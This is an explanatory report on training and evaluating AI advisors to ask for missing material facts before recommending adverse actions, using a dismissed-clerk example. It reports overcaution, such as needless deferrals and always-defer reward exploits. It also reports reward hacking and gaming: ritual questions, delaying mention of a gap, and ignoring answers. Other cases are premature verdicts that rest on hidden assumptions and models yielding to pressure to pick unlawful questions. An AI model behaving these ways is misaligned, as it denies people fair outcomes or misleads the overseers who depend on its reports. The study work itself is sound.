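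Developers have also released stronger models since the Colorado test. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies a different fault, in which an AI agent promises something it cannot deliver, such as a reminder next week. GPT-6.1 Sol made such promises in 4.4% of replies, compared with 45.9% for small open models, and usually said that it could not do what the user asked. The model graded its own replies, so the true figure may be higher. Still, an organisation should measure its current model before assuming that it misses 70–92% of incomplete files. The organisation should also test complete files, since even Claude Opus 5 often asked for more than it needed in the LexPilot test.

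Anyone with suitable guidance documents can repeat the Colorado experiment. Afane and colleagues have published SPEC's code, its prompts and the 250 questions with their correct answers, but not the state's internal guides. An employer would have to supply its own absence policy and procedures, and the quality of the checklist would depend on them. For example, if the policy doesn't define who can approve leave, SPEC can't extract a requirement about it.

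### Turning the rules into a program

SPEC has a language model decide whether the file is complete. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (Toles, Balwani and colleagues, 2025) describes ProADA, a system that uses a computer program for this decision instead. Before the conversation starts, a model translates the eligibility rules for a benefit into code, which then runs on an initially empty record of the applicant.

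When the program looks up a field that has no value, such as the applicant's age, it stops with an error. The system catches the error, and a language model writes a question asking for the missing value. A model converts the reply into a permitted value, such as a number or "yes", and the program runs again. These steps repeat until the program reaches a result.

For the clerk, the program might first check whether she was due at work. If a revised rota showed that she was not, it would find no unexcused absence and would not check for leave. If she was due, it would check whether she came in and, if not, whether anyone had approved the absence. If the code is right, the program cannot skip a field that the result depends on or check one that no longer matters.

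The researchers tested ProADA on BeNYfits, a benchmark built from the plain-English rules for 82 benefits and services in New York City. Each conversation covered several programmes with overlapping rules, and another model played the applicant. The researchers scored the systems by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a system finds most of the programmes a household qualifies for and seldom adds others.

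With GPT-4o, ProADA averaged 55.6, compared with 35.7 when the same model only reasoned before each step. Both asked about 16 questions per conversation. The models without a program often declared too early that they had enough information, and some repeated a question in slightly different words.

The average covers two groups of households, and ProADA outperformed the reasoning prompt in only one of them. On 25 households modelled on the city's population, ProADA scored 60.8 and the reasoning prompt 20.9. On the other 56, which the researchers chose to cover as many different routes through the rules as possible, both methods scored 50.4.

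On that second group, ProADA found 39% of the programmes that households qualified for, compared with 46% for the reasoning prompt. When it found a household eligible, it was right 71% of the time, against 56% for the prompt. It therefore made fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful refusals, a bad trade-off for an advisor whose mistakes take benefits from people. The GPT-4o figures come from a single run of each method, so the small differences may not be reliable.

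ProADA cannot continue if someone answers "I don't know", because the program requires a value and can only return "eligible" or "not eligible". Treating an unknown as "no" would repeat Michigan's mistake of holding an unanswered questionnaire against the claimant. It would be safer to add "unknown" as a permitted value and have the program recommend an inquiry whenever an unknown field could change the result.

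Mistakes in the code are also consistent: if the program omits an exception to a rule, it omits it for everyone. But staff can read the code and test it on known cases before it affects anyone, which they can't do with a model's judgment in a live conversation. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a newer system that makes this easier. A model writes each rule with a citation to the clause that authorises it, and separate software applies the rules, so a reviewer can trace any result back to the legal text.

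This approach suits rules about facts that fit into a field, such as ages, dates and incomes, when the person answering knows them. It works badly for judgements such as whether a pay cut was unreasonable. An employer could use code to check the rota and the number of absences, and a checklist prompt to assess the supervisor's remark, "fine, take the days". The model could then report that the policy does not settle whether the remark counts as approval, whereas a yes-or-no field would force somebody to choose.

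### A separate verdict for missing information

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built at Erste Bank in Austria to check companies' loan applications. Claude Opus 4.8 first reads the 90 paragraphs of the bank's lending policy and extracts the ones that govern what an application must contain. It then checks each application against one rule at a time and gives one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, a recognised exception to the policy, missing information, or manual review required.

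The first stage was stable across five runs. The model extracted 34 to 36 rules in each run, and 33 of the 37 distinct rules appeared in all five, including all 16 that an expert had marked as critical. Because the bank reuses the list, its staff can correct a rule once instead of relying on the model to read the policy correctly for every borrower.

Voboril then ran 36 rules on 11 real applications, which made 396 checks:

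| Verdict | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 290 | 73% |
| Policy exception | 41 | 10% |
| Non-compliant | 38 | 10% |
| Missing information | 25 | 6% |
| Manual review required | 2 | 1% |

Reviewers already knew of 13 policy exceptions in these applications, and the system marked 11 of them. It missed one because the file didn't make clear whether the listed loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one, which arguably called for "missing information" or "manual review". It detected the other but marked the rule as compliant because the application had already disclosed the exception.

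Most of the 25 "missing information" verdicts arose because the application referred to documents that the system could not open. The bank may well have had them, so the right response was to fetch them rather than ask the borrower. An advisor should distinguish a fact that nobody has collected from one that is stored in a system it cannot read.

The system also failed to distinguish missing requirements from failed ones. It marked one application as non-compliant because it contained no industry risk analysis. Voboril counts this as correct on the documents supplied, but those were not the full set. For a consumer loan in the US, the distinction could decide whether the applicant receives a notice of incompleteness or a refusal. The system should mark an application as non-compliant only when there is evidence that the applicant fails the rule, which a missing document rarely provides.

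Voboril reports that the system tended to flag too much and considers this better than overlooking a breach. The evaluation did not count false alarms, because checking all 396 results would have taken too much expert time. It also did not include files with facts deliberately removed, so the share of gaps that the system caught is unknown. The design makes sense for staff who review long files before a decision and can look up what is missing. It would be riskier if a busy lender treated every flag as a reason to refuse.

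### Answer formats and examples that discourage questions

A prompt can prevent a model from deferring by not giving it that option. The prompt in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of racial and economic bias in mortgage decisions, is a clear example. The model had to approve or deny each application and, if it denied, choose from nine official reasons. One was "incomplete application", so a model that judged a file incomplete could report this only by denying the loan. The reasons also included credit history and employment history, although the application details covered neither.

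Forced choices can also hide a model's sensible answers from testers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines tests in which a model had to state how urgently a patient needed care. Some free-text replies gave a different recommendation for each range of a missing blood pressure reading. Until the researchers added a "deferred" category, the scoring converted each of these replies into a single letter, as if the model had picked one option.

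One such category may not be enough. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gives clinical models separate options for asking a question and for passing the case to a clinician. The separate options revealed differences between models that a choice between answering and abstaining had hidden.

A model sometimes asks for missing context even without permission to ask. In the 2026 GermEval competition, teams built systems to recognise German social media posts that could be criminal insults or defamation. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tried 28 combinations of instructions and examples on each of four open models, using 3,263 posts. They told the models to answer only "True" or "False".

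One model, Gemma-4 26B, failed to give either answer 657 times, and 648 of those failures came from a single combination, which split the legal test into six questions and gave no worked examples. The first question was whether the post attacked a living person or a specific group. The model asked for more information on about a fifth of the posts, often with good reason, since a post that insults "them" may not reveal who they are.

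When the researchers added worked examples, each ending in "True" or "False", the model was far more likely to choose one of those answers despite the ambiguity. The examples also raised its average classification score from 0.66 to 0.70 out of 1. The scoring left out posts on which a model gave no usable answer, so a developer could not have told from the score that the better-scoring prompts had almost eliminated the model's questions. The other three models hardly ever asked questions under any prompt, so splitting up the decision does not work for every model.

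Many developers put worked examples in a prompt to show the model the style they want. If every example in the employer's prompt pairs a file with a verdict, the advisor may copy the certainty along with the style. Some examples should end in a question, such as asking the supervisor about the clerk's leave. Others should show the same case with his note already in the file, followed by a verdict.

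## Training the model to ask

A developer who can retrain a model can train it to usually ask for missing context when a file is incomplete, so the behaviour no longer depends on a customer writing the right prompt. Someone first has to write down when the model should ask, because training requires a way to decide which replies are good.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026), which Anthropic published and uses in training, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also treats unnecessary clarifying questions as a fault, at least in simple agentic tasks, and rejects the idea that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

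They call the manager who asks about the warehouse clerk a "principal", someone on whose behalf Claude acts. The clerk is a third party, whose interests count even though she gives no instructions. They compare Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

Their passage on limited context is about Claude discovering apparent fraud while working as an agent. They advise caution because Claude may not know of an innocent explanation and can't always check claims or consult a colleague. They prefer that Claude raise concerns or ask for clarification, ideally before a task begins, rather than act alone. The same reasons apply to an advisor that sees a blank leave record, though in that case the manager would be the one to take the drastic step.

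On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec, which describes its models' intended behaviour, around five values. One of them is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. That should help a model understand what the manager wants, but knowing that doesn't establish whether the clerk had leave.

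A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had told models acting as agents to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. An update in August, listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which could well include the manager's phrase "without notice".

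Customers also have to follow each company's usage policies. OpenAI's October 2025 version barred them from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and essential government services. Anthropic's September 2025 version required customers to have a qualified professional review advice in several similar areas and to disclose the use of AI, but only when the output reached consumers. Both companies revise these policies, so the current text may differ.

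Mowshowitz criticises many of the new Spec's examples for having answers so obvious that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Training data can have the same weakness. A model that learns to ask when a file is nearly empty may still miss the single gap in the clerk's file.

### Learning from examples of good questions

The simplest method is to collect conversations that contain good questions and fine-tune the model to imitate them. In 2024, Andukuri and colleagues automated the collection in STaR-GATE. One model asked questions about a task, a second played a user with a particular background, and a third was given that background and wrote an ideal answer. The researchers kept the conversations that made the ideal answer most probable, fine-tuned the questioner on them and repeated the process. After two rounds, the questioner's answers beat those of the original model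 on 72% of tasks.

The method rewards questions that lead to a better answer, even if they look unremarkable. But the tasks depended on personal preferences, so there was usually something useful to ask. An employer that fine-tuned an advisor only on such conversations would give it few examples of a file that already contains the supervisor's note.

### Judging a question by the conversation that follows

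Preference training compares two replies to the same request and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred one. If a rater sees only the replies, a full answer can easily look better than a question.

Michael Zhang, Knox and Choi addressed this in 2025 by simulating the next turns of a conversation before choosing which response to prefer. For an ambiguous question, they simulated users who meant different things by it, had each one answer the model's clarifying question, and checked whether the model then gave each user the right answer. This improved a standard measure of answer quality by 5% compared with ordinary preference labels. A version that also learned when to answer directly was 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask.

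For the clerk's file, a developer could simulate two managers, one whose supervisor approved the clerk's leave and one whose supervisor did not. An immediate recommendation to dismiss the clerk can be right for only one of them. Asking about leave ranks higher because it can lead to the right recommendation for both.

### Putting a price on questions

Reinforcement learning can train the model on whole conversations. The model questions a user simulator, receives answers and gives a verdict, and the developer scores the result. Subtracting points for each question discourages the model from asking about everything.

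Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and each question deducts 0.1. If asking about leave raises the chance of a correct verdict from 80% to 95%, the expected score rises by 0.45 before the deduction and 0.35 after it. A follow-up that raises the chance from 95% to 97% adds only 0.06, less than the deduction, so training discourages it. A developer could set a larger penalty for an inquiry that takes a week than for a question the manager can answer at once.

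A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same case several times. Attempts that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. If four attempts at the clerk's file earn 1, 1, 0 and −2, the average is zero, so training favours the first two and discourages the last.

Recent studies have tested parts of this design. Their methods for limiting needless questions include penalizing needless deferrals and having the user run out of patience.

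### Abstain-R1: naming what is missing

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write "I don't know" when a question has no reliable answer and to explain why. One of their examples gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, but never defines *y*. A reply that deferred but asked for some other detail would not help answer the question.

They first fine-tuned the model on about 4,600 examples that a larger model had written. For reinforcement learning they drew on 50,000 pairs of problems, choosing about 30% of the training questions from the unanswerable ones. Apart from a point for the correct format, the scoring was:

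| Question | Reply | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Correct answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the wrong explanation | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", with the right explanation | 1 |

A second small model compared each explanation with a reference. Liang and colleagues then removed parts of the training to see what each one did:

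| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: needless "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: right explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No penalty for needless "I don't know" | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No fine-tuning first | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

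Without the penalty, the model needlessly deferred on more than a third of the answerable questions. Without the initial fine-tuning, it still learned to defer but rarely gave the right reason. An advisor with this second flaw might delay the clerk's case without mentioning leave.

As the paper concludes, the full training preserves the original model's performance on answerable questions. But a version trained without unanswerable questions answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly, about ten percentage points more than the full version. Learning to defer therefore left the model less accurate on answerable questions than it would otherwise have been.

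A larger model may not need this training. With five worked examples in its prompt, a model with 32 billion parameters gave the right explanation for 60.1% of the unanswerable questions and answered 70.8% of the answerable ones correctly. It beat Abstain-R1 on both measures and needlessly deferred less often. An employer that has access to a strong model should try putting good worked examples in the prompt before paying for training.

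The scoring would also be too lenient for adverse actions. A wrong answer to an unanswerable question earns zero, while a needless "I don't know" loses a point. Even a model that would get every answerable question right and explain every gap correctly scores better by answering, unless the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds two-thirds. An advisor that followed this scoring could recommend dismissing the clerk even when it thought the file probably lacked a material fact.

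Abstain-R1 also stops after naming the gap. It doesn't receive the missing information and use it, as an advisor would have to.

### Asking a user whose patience may run out

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a model to ask questions and then use the answers to write a prompt for an image generator. They split detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. For example, a request might mention a car but leave out its colour.

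A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant, an open model with 8 billion parameters, then wrote the final image description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in that description, so it had to use the answers as well as collect them.

The researchers trained one version with a patient user, who answered one question for each hidden detail. They trained another with a user who could stop at a point the assistant did not know in advance. The uncertainty pushes the assistant to ask important questions early, without penalizing each question.

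When tested with a patient user, the original model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details, compared with 78.2% for the version trained on patient users and 76.4% for the version trained on impatient ones. When the models could not ask questions, all three recovered less than 19%, so the improvement came almost entirely from the conversation rather than from better guesses. Training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient.

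The models were worse at deciding when to stop asking. When they could choose how many questions to ask, both trained versions generally asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question per hidden detail. Pranav M R and colleagues had trained them only with a fixed number of questions, so they had no practice at deciding when to stop.

In a test with 76 people over 456 rounds, each person looked at a photograph, described it and answered an assistant's questions for as long as they wished. The trained assistant's questions improved the written description roughly twice as much as the original's. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the original, and they finished each round about a minute and a half sooner with the trained one. But its questions were about 21 words longer, and people read and wrote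 more text in total.

The result is encouraging because training against a simulator carried over to real people. But those people could see the photograph throughout and had no reason to mislead the assistant, whereas a manager may know less than he thinks and a clerk may be afraid to answer. Every training request also lacked some information, so the assistant never learned to recognise a complete request.

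### CLEAT: comparing runs with and without a question

A good result after a question doesn't prove that the question helped, because the model might have done equally well without it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, estimate the difference by running the same conversation both ways:

1. Pause the conversation and list a few things the model could ask about.
2. Let the model continue several times as it normally would, including any questions it chooses to ask.
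3. Go back to the same point and run it several more times, but start with one particular question from the list. Keep the user's hidden goal the same.
4. Subtract the average score of the normal runs from the average score of the runs that began with the question. The result is the value of that question to this model.

The scores include a penalty for interaction wherever a benchmark sets one. This is the closest any of these studies comes to penalizing each question.

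For the clerk's incomplete file, suppose a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −2, and asking the question subtracts 0.1. Ten normal runs might give five correct and five wrong verdicts, for an average of −0.5. Ten runs that begin with a question about leave might give nine correct verdicts and one wrong one, for an average of 0.7, or 0.6 after the deduction. Asking therefore raises the average by 1.1. If the file included the supervisor's note, the model might be right nine times out of ten with or without the question, so asking would lower the average by 0.1.

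The question would also have little extra value if the model already asked about leave in its normal runs. CLEAT measures what this particular model does with the answer, even if the model ignores it, whereas the usual value-of-information calculation assumes that whoever receives the answer makes the best use of it.

The runs train a small separate model, the controller, to predict the value of each question, while the main model learns from the runs' scores. The researchers repeat the comparison as training continues because asking becomes more valuable as the main model gets better at using answers, and less valuable as it gets better at working alone. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero, then checks again.

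With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, though some margins were tiny. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the original model. On a test that required asking about vague instructions and proceeding with clear ones, it was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative. When the researchers stopped updating the controller partway through, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points in the six settings they checked.

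CLEAT sometimes answered correctly without having asked enough. On requests with missing information, it answered 48.4% correctly but obtained every required detail in only 34.9%.

Huang and colleagues point out that CLEAT needs many runs from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is hard to arrange in live use. An employer can't ask a real clerk the same question ten times and treat each answer as the first, but constructed files and a simulator make such repeated runs possible.

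### Stopping once the model has found the gap

Earlier tests found that reasoning models often detect missing information but answer anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found that these models detected the gap within roughly the first quarter of their written reasoning, then continued reasoning. Much of what followed could consist of further attempts at a problem they could not solve.

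The researchers trained four models with a reward called SURE:

Reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the reply is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning after the gap is found)

The model should abstain when a question is unanswerable. A second model reads its reasoning and marks the sentence that first identifies the missing information. If that is sentence 10 of 40, three-quarters of the reasoning comes afterwards, and the first model loses 0.375 points.

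Training with SURE raised the rate of correct abstention by 0.175 on average, according to the results section, although the abstract gives the gain as 14.7%. The training also shortened reasoning by 44% and reduced accuracy on answerable questions by only 3 percentage points. A plain penalty for long reasoning also increased abstention, but reduced accuracy by 9 points.

A reward for correct replies alone, with no penalty for long reasoning, also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. SURE's main advantage over this reward was efficiency. The questions came from mathematics and general benchmarks, and the prompt warned the models that information might be missing.

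An advisor would need a modified version. If the clerk's file lacks both the leave approval and her earlier warnings, a penalty that starts at the first gap could discourage the advisor from looking for the second. The developer could start the penalty only after the advisor has checked every item on the organisation's list of material facts.

### A recipe for adverse actions

The following steps combine these methods to train an advisor on decisions about people:

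1. **Collect complete cases.** Choose closed cases in which someone heard the affected person and checked the disputed facts. Successful appeals are useful because they often identify the fact that changed the result. Leave out cases that an agency closed merely because nobody replied.
2. **Remove one material fact.** Ask a specialist to fill the gap with each plausible answer. If the recommendation changes, the fact is material. Then check that the rest of the file doesn't give the answer away.
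3. **Keep both versions.** The complete file calls for a verdict and the incomplete one for a deferral. Where possible, add a complete version in which the missing fact has the opposite value, so that the advisor can't learn to assume it.
4. **Add decoys.** Remove a fact that would not affect the recommendation and keep the verdict as the right response.
5. **Rewrite every version.** Have the requester describe the case naturally, without leaving a blank where the fact used to be.
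6. **Build the simulator.** Give each simulated person only what that person would know. The manager has seen the leave system, the supervisor remembers a conversation, and the clerk knows what she was told.
7. **Train in two stages.** Fine-tune the model on a sample of good questions and verdicts, then use reinforcement learning on complete conversations.

For the clerk, this gives a family of four files:

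| File | What it contains about her leave | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in her favour | The supervisor's message approving the three days | Recommend no action |
| Complete, against her | A note that nobody asked for leave, and her admission | Recommend a penalty under the policy |
| Incomplete | Only the blank leave record | Ask about approval or recommend an inquiry |
| Decoy | The note and her admission, but nothing about where she went | Recommend a penalty under the policy |

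A decoy file can be as short as an incomplete one and leave equally obvious questions open. To tell them apart, the advisor has to work out whether the answers to those questions matter under the rule.

A developer may not need a large training set. The image study used only 290 requests for training, though deciding whether a dismissal is fair is harder than describing a photograph. A few hundred carefully checked families would be a reasonable start. They should cover many kinds of missing context, or the advisor may just learn to mention leave whenever it sees an attendance log.

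None of these training studies used adverse actions. The evidence for each step comes from elsewhere:

| Step | Where researchers have tried something similar | Tested on adverse actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a material fact | Colorado unemployment files | Yes, to test finished models but not to train them |
| Keep complete and incomplete versions | Chinese civil cases, maths problems | No |
| Fine-tune first, then penalise needless deferrals | Abstain-R1's questions | No |
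| Train with a simulator that holds the missing facts | Image requests, travel planning | No |
| Compare runs with and without a question | Travel planning, customer service | No |
| Add decoys and opposite versions, and limit what each simulated person knows | Inferred from the failures of models and agencies | No |

### Setting the rewards

A developer could give the advisor 1 point for a correct verdict on a complete file or a deferral on an incomplete one, no points for a needless deferral, and −2 for a wrong verdict on a complete file or any verdict on an incomplete one. A premature verdict should lose points even when the fact that the developer removed would have supported it. Otherwise, if most clerks with similar files had no leave, the advisor would gain points by assuming that this clerk had none.

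The table compares three advisors. One always defers. Another always gives a verdict, which is correct whenever the file is complete. The third, the selective advisor, gives correct verdicts on 90% of complete files and needlessly defers on the rest. It defers on 80% of incomplete files and gives premature verdicts on the rest.

| Advisor | 10% of files incomplete | 50% incomplete | 90% incomplete |
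|---|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Always gives a verdict | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.70 |
| Selective | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

With these rewards, the selective advisor does best on a set balanced between complete and incomplete files, but it outperforms an advisor that always defers only while fewer than 60% of the files are incomplete. When 90% are incomplete, it earns half as much reward as an advisor that always defers without reading them. An agency that trained an advisor on files like those in the Colorado trial, where adjudicators usually sought more facts, could teach it to defer every time.

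Deducting a point for each needless deferral only partly helps. If 90% of the files were incomplete, an advisor that always deferred would still earn 0.80, compared with 0.44 for the selective advisor. It would be better to train on equal numbers of complete and incomplete files and, as in Abstain-R1, give only 0.3 points for correctly deferring and the other 0.7 for identifying the right missing fact. An advisor that always wrote "I need more information" would then earn 0.15 on the balanced set and 0.27 on the set with 90% incomplete files. The selective advisor's scores would not change if it identified the right fact every time it correctly deferred.

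The rewards also determine how cautious the advisor should be on a single file. With the original four values, an advisor that always judges complete files correctly should defer when the chance of a missing material fact is above 25%. If a needless deferral loses a point, the threshold rises to 40%. The organisation should base the rewards, like the penalty in Chow's rule, on the harm each kind of mistake would do.

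### Shortcuts the model may learn

Training strengthens whatever behavior earns points, and a model can often earn them without examining the file properly. One likely shortcut is to ask "Is there any other context I should know?" before every verdict, which sounds careful and will sometimes turn up the missing fact. Awarding points only for questions about the fact that the developer removed, and deducting points for questions when the file is complete, discourages this habit. The model should not lose points for requesting a hearing that the employer's procedure requires.

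Training a model to ask questions as a ritual could also affect its behaviour in other situations. Askell and Carlsmith warn that a model taught to recommend professional help even when doing so is no use may generalise that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is helping. A model that has to ask a question before every verdict might learn something similar.

The advisor may also pack several questions into one. In the image study, the models could ask only a fixed number of questions, and their questions became longer after training. The researchers suggest that the extra reading and writing may add to the user's burden. If the clerk receives a single question with eight parts, a penalty per question has failed to limit the clerk's work. The developer can instead penalize the model for each fact it requests, with an extra penalty for private information such as a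 diagnosis.

It is harder to notice when the advisor ignores an answer, because the conversation looks thorough. For example, the advisor may ask about leave, and recommend a penalty even after the supervisor confirms it. To catch this, the developer can run the conversation twice, with the supervisor confirming the leave once and denying it once. The advisor should get full points only if it reaches the right verdict both times. CLEAT's comparison also helps, because a question earns no value if the advisor does equally well without the answer.

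The model can sometimes infer the expected response from how a file is written. If the developer creates incomplete files by deleting a sentence and leaves the complete ones untouched, the model can learn to spot abrupt transitions or shorter text. Rewriting every version and adding decoys removes most of these clues. To check for remaining clues, the developer can give a simple classifier only the length and style of each file. If the classifier can predict which files are incomplete, the advisor can probably use the same clues.

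The scoring models are another weak point. A lenient judge might accept "I need details about her employment" as a request for the leave approval. Liang and colleagues therefore used a strict judge in training, and they used a different model for the final evaluation. Under SURE, a model could reduce the penalty by delaying any mention of the gap until late in its reasoning. The researchers checked for this and found that their models mostly shortened the reasoning instead.

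If the simulated people always tell the truth, the advisor can learn to believe whoever is typing. When every simulated manager who says "she had no leave" is right, asking the manager is the easiest way to earn points, and the advisor has no reason to suggest contacting the supervisor. Some simulated managers should therefore guess from a blank leave record, and some simulated supervisors should forget or give answers that protect themselves. The advisor should earn full points only if it asks how the manager or supervisor knows.

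## Testing the behaviour before and after release

Training scores only measure how an advisor behaves with the files and simulated people it practised on. A proper test needs new files and new simulated people. This is equally true when an organisation has only changed the prompt of a finished model.

### Building the test files

The four-file families from the training recipe, each with two complete files, an incomplete one and a decoy, also work as tests. The developer should write new families about situations the advisor has not trained on, and keep some private so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

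*PROSE* (2026), a paper on models that lean towards guilty verdicts, gives rules for removing the support for one necessary condition of a criminal charge. The editor may only delete text and make small repairs to the grammar. The remaining facts must not imply the deleted one, and the editor may not replace it with a statement that the event never happened. In the clerk's case, the editor could delete the supervisor's message but could not write "she had no leave" in its place, because that would supply an answer.

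Specialists should then label each file independently, recording whether it is complete and, if not, which fact is missing and what verdict each possible answer would support. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model built at Thomson Reuters, recommends starting with a small batch full of awkward cases. The specialists label it separately, discuss their differences and revise the instructions before they label the rest. A neutral expert settles any disagreement they can't resolve.

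Some disagreement among specialists will remain. For *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), nine US attorneys checked the researchers' labels for 200 job-interview questions. They agreed with 97.7% of the "lawful" labels but only 86.7% of the "unlawful" ones, mostly because they thought the answer depended on context. If specialists still can't agree whether a file is complete, the developer should report the results for that file separately from the main scores.

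Each family also needs a version in which the requester pushes for a verdict. When Nghiem and colleagues had 18 models choose interview questions from a list, unlawful questions made up no more than 6.6% of any model's choices under ordinary conditions. After a memo citing company policy or an insurer's demands, the share exceeded 40% for the worst models. GPT-5.4 stayed at 0.6% under the insurance memo, but in general a model's behaviour without pressure did not reliably predict its behaviour under pressure. An advisor that asks about leave when a manager applies no pressure may therefore skip the question when the manager adds that head office wants the matter settled today.

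### Five separate scores

The test should be a conversation. If the advisor asks the supervisor about leave, it receives what the supervisor would know, and then it has to continue. The developer scores five things:

| Score | How to calculate it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Premature verdicts | Share of incomplete files that get a verdict before the missing fact arrives | Recommending dismissal from a blank leave record |
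| Needless deferrals | Share of complete files and decoys on which the advisor defers | Asking about leave when the supervisor's note is in the file |
| Right gap named | Share of incomplete files on which it identifies the missing fact | "Is there any other context?" |
| Answer used | Share of incomplete files on which it reaches the right verdict after each possible answer | Recommending a penalty whether or not she had leave |
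| Questions asked | Average number of facts requested, counted separately for complete and incomplete files | Sending the clerk one question with eight parts |

A provisional verdict counts as premature if somebody could have supplied the missing fact in time. Waiting for a hearing that the employer's procedure requires does not count as a needless deferral.

A single average would hide important differences between advisors. One might defer on every incomplete file but ask about the wrong thing, and another might ask the right question but ignore the answer. In the Colorado scores, for example, a model got credit for answering "inconclusive" regardless of which gap it had found.

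Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If an advisor defers on 70 of 100 incomplete files, its true rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 78%. The developer should run each file several times, because the same model can ask a question on one run and skip it on the next.

### InsufficiencyBench and the F2 score

*InsufficiencyBench* (Vincent, Calloway and colleagues, 2026), a test built by lawyers and published in August, measures whether models identify the right missing facts. It has 202 legal queries covering six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions. There are 58 base queries and 144 versions with material facts missing. Practising attorneys annotated them. One query describes a goat that injured two farmhands, but omits which state's law applies and who owned the goat.

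The main measure combines precision (P), the share of the gaps a model names that are real, with recall (R), the share of the real gaps that it names:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

F2 runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to recall than to precision. Missing one real fact always lowers the score by more than naming four needless ones.

Suppose the clerk's file lacks two material facts: whether she had leave and whether she had an earlier warning. One advisor asks about eight things, including both facts, so its precision is 0.25, its recall is 1, and its F2 is 0.63. A second advisor asks only about leave, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F2 is 0.56. The first advisor scores higher on F2 despite asking six needless questions. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, reverses the order, with 0.40 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

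F2 is more suitable for a lawyer who can ignore an unnecessary question in a second than for a suspended clerk who may need a day to answer each question while her suspension continues.

None of the ten leading models that Vincent and colleagues tested scored above 0.46, even on this forgiving measure. Median recall was 0.44, so a typical model overlooked more than half of the missing facts. Some models hedged every answer, and others made up an assumption and didn't mention it. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly.

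That last finding depends on the complete queries. Chen and colleagues evaluated their own model on only the 144 incomplete ones. That test still penalises a model for naming gaps that aren't there, but it can't show how often the model would delay a complete case. Their grader also gave the same credit for naming a gap, asking about it, or giving an answer that depended on it. A developer testing an advisor should score these three responses separately.

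### Gaps that appear during the work

In a real case, an advisor may have to open several documents before it can tell that something is missing, whereas it can see all of a short query at once. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks built around this problem. Each task has three to five gaps, most of which appear only when the model explores the code or data. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

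To check that the gaps were hidden, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had access.

The models could ask a simulated colleague for help. If a question targeted one of the gaps, the colleague supplied the answer. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question". The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

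| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, had to ask | Programming tasks, all facts given | Programming tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |

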